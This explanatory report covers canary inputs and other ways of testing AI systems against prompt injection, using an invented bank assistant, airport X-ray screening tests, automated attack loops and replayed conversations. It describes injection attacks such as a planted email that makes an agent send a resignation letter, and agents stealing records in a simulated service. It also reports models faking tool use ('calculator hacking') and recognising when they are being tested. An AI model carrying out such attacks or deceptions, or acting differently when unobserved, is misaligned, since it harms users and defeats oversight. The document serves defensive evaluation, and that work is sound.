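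Chauhan and Revankar used open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for the parts of their work that need access to a model's internals. On a small set of scenarios, whose size they do not give, the credential alarm caught every leak without a false alarm. It did so with and without calibration, so this test could hardly show a benefit from calibrating.

The alarm did much worse on broader tests. On a mixture of public prompt injection benchmarks, searching only for the fake credentials caught 30% of attacks, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. In 50 invented 20-turn conversations where the attacker extracted secrets a little at a time, fake credentials caught only 6% of attacks, while a monitor that added up the estimated leakage over the whole conversation caught 90%. The prototype also does not check the arguments of tool calls, which is a serious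 gap because agents often use credentials there rather than in their written answers.

The formula's assumption that the choice is random is also doubtful. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave AI agents a simulated records service to break into. In two exploratory sessions, an agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model found a real key that the service leaked and never looked at the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a fake key in its place.

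The main experiment had 60 sessions with a smaller model of 4 billion parameters. With the leak open, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. It stole nothing in the 20 sessions where the leak was closed, or in the 20 where a fake key replaced it. In this experiment, the fake key prevented no more theft than closing the leak did. But it also revealed the attacker, and the service cut the agent off in 19 of the 20 sessions with the fake key.

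Fake credentials normally produce few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them, but an AI agent may do so anyway. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the fake one, used it and lost access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends reversible responses, such as the experiment's 15-minute block. For the bank, an alarm from a fake credential is a good reason to pause an agent, but not proof of an attack.

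### How much a passed check is worth

A pass in known-answer detection shows that the detection model returned the key for one text on one occasion. How much this should reassure the bank depends on the attacker. Suppose that one letter in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction and that the check flags 1% of clean letters. If the check misses 7% of attacks, a letter that passes has about a one in 14,000 chance of containing a hidden instruction. If an informed attacker reduces the detection rate to 1.5%, that chance is about one in 1,000, almost the same as before the check.

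A pass also covers only the kind of attack the check was built to find. In its original evaluation, DataSentinel missed none of the prompt-stealing attacks, which all came from one attack program. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of a larger collection of prompt-leaking requests. Many such requests simply ask for the system prompt and contain nothing that looks like a hijacked instruction.

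Canary words and fake credentials usually trigger no alert, which is harder to interpret than a returned key. Even if the bank has used its own canary inputs to rule out a broken alarm, the secret may have leaked in a form the software does not recognise.

Even a working check should not be the only safeguard against a contaminated letter triggering a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends using such detectors alongside limits on what an agent is allowed to do. If the bank requires a person to approve every refund above a certain amount, that limit still applies when the detector misses a contaminated letter.

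## Fictional threats in airport X-ray screening

For more than two decades, airports have tested security screeners with software that occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of passengers' bags they are checking. The technique, called threat image projection, shows whether a screener would notice a real weapon. It tests people instead of AI systems, but airports have had to work out how realistic a planted test must look, how often to send one and how many results make a reliable score.

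*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) sets out how the US Federal Aviation Administration would compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats. The European *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) calls for a minimum and a maximum share of bags with projected threats, and for regular changes to the stock of images so that screeners don't learn to recognise them. The technical requirements are in a secret annex because smugglers could misuse them. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the image libraries the government has approved.

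### One event at the checkpoint

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of records from a European airport. Screeners there changed position about every 20 minutes, and whoever moved to the X-ray machine logged in with a personal ID. A test then went as follows:

1. The software picked a bag and one of about 1,000 stored threat images, and merged the threat into the X-ray picture at a random position. It did this to 2.9% of bags. Rates of 1% to 4% are usual.
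2. The screener examined the picture and pressed a button if something looked suspicious.
3. A message immediately told the screener that the threat was fictional.
4. The system recorded a hit, or a miss if the screener had not reacted.
5. The screener examined the picture again without the fictional threat, since the bag could also contain a real one.

Screeners also get a message when they miss a projected threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. If a screener presses the button when the software has not added a threat to the image, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives.

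In this canary input, the stored image is the payload, the software's record is the marker, and pressing the button is the expected result. The screener learns about the marker from a message that appears only after they respond, but before anyone opens the bag or calls the police, so the test causes little more than a short delay.

Teams that copy the method can easily forget the second look at the bag. If the invented bank sends a canary and an alert follows, staff may attribute the alert to the test even if a real attack arrived at the same time. They should check that the alert refers to the canary's document and that nothing else needs explaining.

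Airports use a different version for checked luggage. The operators often sit away from the passengers, so the software can show them complete images of fictional bags. Some of these bags are harmless, so the airport can count false alarms. At the cabin checkpoint, the screener can see the actual bag, so the software can only add a threat to the image of that bag. An alarm without a projected threat may be a mistake or a real find, and the record does not distinguish between them.

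This matters because some screeners raise the alarm much more readily than others. Among the 333 cabin screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the rate of alarms without a projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener who raises the alarm over every third bag will catch many fictional bombs without being especially good at recognising them. The clean letters that the bank sends for comparison guard against the same problem.

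### Why screeners need frequent tests

People often overlook things they rarely encounter. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of bags, volunteers missed 46% of rare threats.

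According to the research review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people need more convincing before they report one, decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image.

Professional training does not remove the effect, which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found in US airport officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of X-ray images, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again. This is encouraging for threat image projection, which also makes threats more common.

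Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how researchers had earlier tried seven changes to the task to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer worked, and they also increased false alarms. In an experiment that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 98% of simulated bags contained a threat, and false alarms also rose. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over a second reading of each case.

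Frequent tests may also not help screeners detect threats that the tests rarely include. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A screener who sees a fictional gun every day may still miss an unusual kind of bomb.

A language model does not need similar practice. Its parameters stay fixed while it serves customers, so processing a thousand harmless letters does not make the bank's assistant worse at handling the next one. The bank can therefore choose the number of canaries based on how precisely and quickly it wants to measure the assistant's performance. Its fraud analysts, however, are people waiting for rare events, so an occasional canary that reaches them might help for the same reason that fictional threats help screeners.

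### How real the images look

Projected threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first interviewed nine screeners about how they could tell that the images were fake. The most common complaints were about position. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe (a placement artefact), or lie at an angle among straight objects (an alignment artefact). Other images had no visible flaw but made little sense, such as one of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

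The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 images from 14 X-ray machines at their airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image on seven-point scales. The researchers had deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed at work. After correcting for this, they found that 24% of images contained a placement or alignment artefact and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. Some images had both problems, and 34% had at least one.

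Most of the problems occurred in images of trays holding loose items such as shoes, wallets and laptops. An artefact or unrealistic scenario appeared in 65% of the images with a threat projected onto loose items, compared with 8% of those with a threat projected into a bag. A full bag has more places where an extra object looks natural.

An unrealistic image is a problem only if it changes the result. To test whether it does, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, reused the 600 images in a simulated screening task with 83 screeners. A quarter of the images each screener saw contained a threat. They then estimated how each characteristic of an image affected the chance that a screener would miss the threat.

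Screeners found misaligned threats more easily, but placement artefacts, such as a bomb that passes through a shoe, made no measurable difference. The suggested explanation is that an object at an odd angle attracts attention before the screener knows what it is, but a screener can notice a placement artefact only after seeing the threat.

The alignment artefact had a small effect on the airport's overall miss rate. Without it, screeners would have missed an affected image 6.5 percentage points more often. About one image in six had the artefact, so the overall miss rate would have risen by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. This estimate depends on causal assumptions, because the researchers analysed existing images and did not vary the artefacts experimentally.

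The bag's simplicity mattered much more. When the researchers excluded images of bags with few or well-separated items, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. The software puts threats into both simple and complicated bags, but a smuggler would presumably choose a complicated one.

A canary document can be too easy in the same way. If the bank hides its instruction in a three-line letter, the test may overstate the system's performance even if the letter contains nothing artificial, because a fraudster could bury the instruction in twenty pages of correspondence. The bank should vary the length and clutter of its canaries and report results separately for each kind. It should still include some simple ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise airports to keep projecting some threats onto loose items, since screeners might otherwise stop looking there.

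Clues that an item is a test can also come from outside the item. None of the nine interviewed screeners had noticed a sound or delay that signalled a projected image. For the bank, the equivalent clues would be an account with no history, or test uploads that always arrive at three in the morning. These clues matter more if the system under test can use them, and some models recognise tests.

### How many events make a reliable score

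Airports use the results to judge individual screeners. Under EU rules, a screener who scores below a threshold must take extra training, so a few unusually difficult bags should not be enough to cause a bad score. Buser and colleagues used 1,199,838 events from 728 screeners to find out how many events a fair score requires.

They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. It runs from 0, when all the variation is due to chance, to 1, when none of it is. They split each screener's events at random into two groups, calculated a score for each group, and checked how closely the two scores agreed across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times.

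Reliability increased with the number of events as a standard formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score, and r₂ is the reliability after multiplying the number of events by k. In the first half-year, 93 events gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. For decisions that affect a person, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 events, and ideally above 0.9, which took 357. The average screener had 345 events in half a year, or about two a day.

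Over the four years, the scores became less useful. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 events, and reaching 0.9 took 728, more than any screener had. As the average hit rate rose past 90%, good screeners had less room to score above the average. Hofer and Schwaninger found a similar problem in 2005. Even over seven months, the scores for cabin baggage were too unreliable for judging individual screeners, while scores from a more difficult set of images for checked luggage were much more consistent.

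Detection at the airport may have improved because the screeners became better at their work or because they learned the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. An operator of canary inputs would face the same uncertainty if its pass rate rose from 80% to 95%. The defences could be stronger, or somebody could have tuned them to the canaries.

The airport also ran more realistic covert tests, sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests with the screeners' scores on projected threats. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher. Screeners overall passed only 79% of the covert tests, which was lower than their average score on projected threats.

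Detection rates for projected threats therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones but overstate how many real threats the screeners would catch. A canary pass rate probably has the same limitation. The bank can reasonably use it to compare this month with last month, but if it stops 95% of canaries, it shouldn't tell its board that it stops 95% of attacks.

### How many canaries an AI system needs

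The airport's figure of 100 or more events per screener does not carry over directly, because it depends on how much screeners differ from one another, and the bank has only one assistant. The bank wants to know how often that assistant fails. This is fairly simple to calculate if each canary has the same chance of failing and the trials are independent (the result of one does not affect the chances of another).

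Suppose first that none of the canaries fail. As with the bank's twenty clean trials before launch, the true miss rate could still be above zero. The largest miss rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of no misses in n trials is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n. This is the 95% upper bound. For 300 trials, it is about 1%.

If some canaries fail, the bank can estimate the pass rate p with a 95% margin of error of about

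1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a measured pass rate of 80%, the margin is 11 points after 50 trials and 3.5 points after 500.

| Canaries sent | Upper bound on the miss rate if none fail | Margin of error if 80% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many canaries. If the bank measures 80% in March and 75% in April with 50 canaries each month, it has learned very little about whether the assistant got worse.

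Noticing a sudden fault takes far fewer canaries. Suppose the filter stops running on some servers and 20% of canaries fail. The probability that at least one of ten canaries fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so ten a day will probably reveal the fault within a day.

Canaries may also fail when nothing has changed, because the model's answers vary. If each canary normally fails 1% of the time and the bank runs ten a day, at least one will fail on about 10% of days, or 35 days a year. Staff who investigate 35 times and find nothing new will probably start to ignore the alarm. Each failure is still a miss and should be logged, but the bank may want a stricter rule for waking an engineer at night.

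| Rule for raising the alarm | Days a year with an alarm at the normal 1% failure rate | Chance of catching the 20% fault on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure among 10 canaries | 35 | 89% |
| At least 2 failures among 10 canaries | 1.6 | 62% |
| At least 3 failures among 30 canaries | 1.2 | 96% |

With ten canaries, the bank has to choose between frequent false alarms and slower detection, but thirty would let it largely avoid both. If it stays with ten and waits for two failures, it still has a 95% chance of catching the fault within three days.

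Small faults are much harder to find. The routing error at Anthropic described earlier affected 0.8% of requests at first. Even if every misrouted canary had failed and no others had, an operator would have needed 373 canaries for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. At ten a day, that takes more than five weeks. In practice, a 0.8% fault would also be hard to distinguish from a normal failure rate of 1%. An operator that knows its system runs on several groups of servers would do better to send canaries to each group than to rely on chance.

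### Why similar canaries count for less

All these figures assume independent trials, and repeated canaries often aren't independent. If the bank sends the same document 300 times and the assistant handles it correctly every time, the bank has good evidence about that document but hardly any about other hidden instructions. Changing the customer's name and the refund amount doesn't add much evidence.

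Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem that gives a rough idea of its size. If canaries come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then n canaries are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that the bank writes 30 different attacks and sends ten variants of each. With ρ at 0.5, its 300 canaries are worth about 55, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 1% to more than 5%. If the variants in each group always pass or fail together, the 300 canaries are worth only 30.

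Timing can create the same problem. Ten canaries sent in one minute may all reach the same server, and a test that runs every morning at nine will miss a fault that lasts from noon until two. Spreading canaries over the day at random times helps with both.

Airport regulators limit similarity among projected threats by requiring a varied image library. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows projected threats to count as a screener's regular training only if the library has at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles. It also requires pictures of each article from several angles. For its canaries, the bank should likewise record separately how many attacks it has written and how many documents it has sent.

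The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also adjusts its image library according to the results. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one. If screeners often miss an image, the agency may check whether it is unrealistically difficult. This keeps the test informative but changes what the score means. If an operator replaces easy canaries with hard ones, the pass rate will fall even if the system has stayed the same. To avoid confusion, the operator can keep a fixed set for comparisons over time and report results from the changing set separately.

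### Tests that stop without anyone noticing

The same audit found that the tests had sometimes stopped. The new X-ray machines that TSA introduced at some airports between 2009 and 2012 were not compatible with the projection software, so the function remained off for an extended period. Some older machines ran the tests but could not upload the results automatically, and some airports did not submit them by hand.

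In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted its data. TSA also used the incomplete results to decide which images to replace. GAO considered the data too unreliable to publish national trends.

A canary programme can fail in the same way. If the bank's dashboard shows only misses, a day without misses looks the same as a day when the sending program crashed. The bank should count the canaries it sent, the canaries that reached the assistant and the results that came back, and raise an alarm if the three numbers differ. It should repeat this check whenever it moves to a new model or new servers, since TSA lost its tests during an upgrade, which is also when faults are most likely.

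### People who learn and models that don't

Screeners know that the software tests them, but they don't know which bags it will use. Knowing about the tests may be part of the benefit, because a screener who expects a fictional bomb has a reason to keep looking. The immediate message also helps screeners learn from each threat they miss.

Telling an assistant afterwards that it obeyed a hidden instruction has no lasting effect unless its operator stores the message or uses it in training, so the feedback has to go to the engineers. They may be tempted to add that canary's payload to a list of forbidden phrases. The assistant will then pass that test but may still fail close variants of it. European airport rules limit a similar risk in classroom and computer training by allowing trainers to use a smaller selection of images, built around those that screeners most often miss, only once per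 screener in three years. The bank could withhold some canaries from the engineers who build the defences, and use those canaries to check whether a repair works more generally.

Projected threats appear only after the bag has entered the machine, so they also don't test pat-downs or hand searches. Buser and colleagues therefore advise against replacing covert tests with projection. They add that screeners who see threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it added no threat. The bank's equivalent of a covert test is a document uploaded through the customer website, which also tests the upload page and the text extraction.

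The largest difference is that a low miss rate protects the bank less than it protects the airport. One screener's blind spot affects the bags that screener examines, whereas a weakness in the bank's assistant is present for every customer. A fraudster can also easily try again. With a miss rate of 1%, someone who submits 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A smuggler whose first bag fails the X-ray probably can't keep trying. The bank can similarly limit repeated attempts by suspending uploads from an account after the first alert, and it can test the suspension by sending a canary from a test account.

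## Testing with automated attackers and replayed conversations

A fraudster who can keep trying can learn from each failure. A fixed set of canary inputs does not imitate this, so AI developers have built automated attackers that learn from failure too. They mostly run these attackers against copies or simulations of their systems, where a successful attack harms nobody. OpenAI has also begun to replay old conversations through new models before release, to see how those models would respond to ordinary users.

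### How an automated attack loop works

If the invented bank ran an attack loop against a copy of its assistant, it would repeat five steps:

1. An attacking model writes a customer letter with a hidden instruction to refund a particular account.
2. The copy of the assistant reads the letter and responds.
3. A judge, which can be a simple program or another model, decides whether the attack worked.
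4. The software stores the letter, the response and the verdict.
5. The attacking model uses the stored results to write a new letter.

The last step matters most because attacks that adapt can defeat defences that stop a fixed list of attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found. Judging whether an attack worked is easy in the bank's case because a program only has to search the proposed refunds for the account number. Judging whether an answer was misleading is harder, and developers usually use a model to do it.

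### Atlas and Gemini

OpenAI uses such a loop to harden Atlas, its browsing agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on the successes and failures of its own attacks. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, repeating this process several times before finalizing it. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over real ones.

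The draft attacks therefore run against a simulated agent, not in a customer's browser. In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email in the user's inbox and sends the letter. Some attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

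OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks that worked and had released it to all Atlas users by December 22, 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the injection and warned the user. This is weak evidence of general improvement because OpenAI had used the same attack to harden the agent. The company published no success rates, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

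Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against Gemini models in a controlled environment, with synthetic data and without the safeguards that surround the model in Google's products. Attacks on Gemini 2.0 without defences succeeded more than 70% of the time. When the researchers added defences and adapted the attacks to them, the success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases, as SecurityWeek reported. Google then made Gemini 2.5 more resilient by training it to resist such attacks, but Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune.

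The 70% figure does not show how often an attack would work on a Gmail user, because Gmail has other safeguards, which Google tests separately. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google's security staff catalogue new attacks and generate variants of them. They keep some variants out of training and use them to test defences. They then simulate attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a given defence, using a standard set of test material. The difference shows how much the defence contributes, but Gavish gives no results.

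The bank could run the same comparison with its injection filter, but only on a copy of the system, because switching off the filter in production would expose customers to real attacks.

### CART and the meaning of a failure rate

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft researchers in September 2026, describes a more general attack loop. A Challenger writes the tests, a Target responds, and a Judge evaluates the response. The loop covers 12 kinds of risk, such as prompt injection, false claims and unnecessary refusals. It first tests each kind once, then devotes more of its budget to those where it finds failures.

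It mostly chooses the next kind of risk by Thompson sampling. For each kind r, with f failures in n tests so far, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is:

θᵣ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

The program then tests the kind of risk with the highest number drawn. Three failures in five tests give an average draw of 57%. An untested kind would still get the higher draw 43% of the time, so the program still tests it. After ten tests of a kind without a failure, its average draw falls to 8%, and the program rarely returns to it.

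In one run of 99 rounds, the opening scan of 12 tests found no failures. The thirteenth test produced the first failure, and 58 of the 87 tests after the scan went to the two weakest areas. A tester who had stopped after one clean test of each kind would have missed both weaknesses. The Challenger also has to vary features such as the setting, language or format so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful attack.

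CART attacked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rather than live products. The agents among them had imitation email, file and database tools that recorded each call and returned a fixed answer. A planted canary showed whether an agent had followed a hidden instruction. Developers still have to check that a test environment is properly closed, since one evaluation of AI models led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

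For every target that had a comparison, the loop found a higher share of failures than a replay of the original test cases. The difference was largest for agents, where the original cases found almost no failures. In a separate experiment targeting the model Kimi K2.6, fixed prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge. The adaptive loop produced rates between 8% and 77%, depending on the Challenger and the Judge.

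A range that wide shows why Zhang and colleagues warn against reading these rates as the frequency of failures in real use. The loop is designed to return to whatever has failed before. The Judge also influences the result twice, first by scoring an answer and then by guiding what the loop tries next. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the failure rate had almost stopped changing after 285 tests, but it settled at 28% with Claude as the Judge and 77% with Gemini. A stable failure rate can therefore still depend heavily on which model is the Judge.

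In one set of standard tests for harmful requests, the loop often found failures unrelated to break-ins, such as unnecessary refusals and false or revealing statements about the model's identity. In another set, prompt injections rarely succeeded. The bank would learn more from the individual attacks that worked than from the overall success rate. It could replace the payloads in those attacks with harmless ones and send a few to the live assistant as canary inputs.

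### Replaying real conversations

An attack loop looks for rare, bad cases, so it says little about how often ordinary users will encounter a fault. OpenAI estimates this with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed.
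2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's answer and everything that followed.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the familiar kinds.
5. After release, count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates.

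Suppose the new model harasses the user in 12 of 100,000 replayed conversations. The forecast is then 12 cases per 100,000 answers after release. The last step can prove that forecast wrong, and few safety tests allow such a check.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment or instructions for violence, and others were forms of deception, such as lying about using a tool.

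The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. If the bank's assistant reaches its model through the API and reads uploaded documents, the published results cover almost none of the situations that worry the bank. The method could still work if the bank replayed its own conversations and had permission to use them.

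### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with two simpler ways to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. One used hard prompts, which are messages from real use that had made an earlier model misbehave. The other used the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast.

Hard prompts were available only for forbidden content. In 13 cases, the frequency of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

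Replay's advantage over hard prompts is a little less impressive in detail. Three of the six errors from hard prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to those prompts, so the forecast was a tie, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 out of 10 and hard prompts in 7 out of 10, but these numbers are small. Across all 27 cases, including those with little change, replay was right in 20 and hard prompts in 16.

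Replay also predicts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7.

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use, the researchers registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each category with this formula:

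loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of real answers sampled, and K is the number that contained the misbehaviour. The loss is lower when the predicted rate makes the observed count more likely. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the hypothesis failed. The p-value was 0.66, which also provides no support for the hypothesis.

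One reason is that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a good forecast. By the simpler measure of how many times too high or too low a forecast was, replay was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, but an operator cannot know that in advance, so the old rates are worth keeping as a second forecast.

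The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made partly after its release. The researchers registered a first version on March 6, 2026, then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. They first looked at the real results the next day. Later they corrected two errors in the data for the simpler forecasts, and both corrections made replay look worse. Replay still predicted rates better than hard prompts did (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation.

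The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the new answers with the original ones. The model and the conversations were the same, so any systematic difference had to come from the surrounding software and tools, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that the replay software generated answers differently from the production software, and they have since fixed this.

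Replay was better at finding calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. The researchers established this in hindsight, for one fairly common behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that replay would reveal rarer ones.

### Replaying agents without real tools

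Agents are harder to replay because their actions have consequences. A new model with access to live tools could leak data or delete files during the replay, which is the harm the test is supposed to predict, but without tools it could not do the task.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original tool responses and a copy of the code from the time of the session. It could also search a database of past tool calls and had read-only access to network services.

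The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a GPT-5.4-based judge pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The imitation tools also ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned them and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a judge built on another model might still detect differences.

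Outsiders who lack private conversations can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. On average, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In the six categories most closely related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat can therefore give an outside auditor a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves, but it would be a poor basis for testing an assistant that proposes refunds.

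### Whether models can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell test inputs from real use. It can spoil a test if the model behaves better, or just differently, when it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
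|---|---|---|---|
| The model classifies the conversation as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or score it | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

For the first measure, a fresh copy of the model read each conversation and decided where it came from. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it misjudged real conversations, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

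These figures are encouraging for replay, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it may notice the difference in style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model wrote a conversation affects how real it looks. Every model they asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with other models, even after the researchers removed and regenerated up to the last nine messages. The 5.1% may therefore not apply to every new model, although these results don't prove that models can detect a replay.

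Li and colleagues also tested how well 12 models could separate 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Later models may therefore recognize hand-written tests that current models mistake for real conversations.

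A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for unprompted remarks about being tested in simulated research tasks that gave models a chance to sabotage safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and in 26.5% when it could not. The rates for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. The researchers found no sabotage, but they could not rule out that a model would behave differently if it were sure it was not being watched.

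### Making hand-written canaries more realistic

Souly and colleagues separate two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested, the environment and the task. They built a close imitation of Claude Code and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. Even the best model could tell these sessions from real ones with only 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they put the sabotage tasks into the same environment, the models recognised them as tests much more easily.

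A canary input sent to a live system already has a real environment, so its designer mainly has to make the task realistic. In the bank's case, the assistant should be suspicious of a hidden instruction to refund a strange account, whether it comes from the bank or from a fraudster. The test result is misleading only if the assistant reacts to something that a fraudster's letter would not contain, such as an account number of 12345678 or a customer called Test User.

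Developers can use a model to make a test more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with Petri, a program in which one model invents a situation to test another. At each turn, the method drafts several versions of the next message, asks a copy of the tested model what looks artificial, revises the drafts and keeps the most convincing one.

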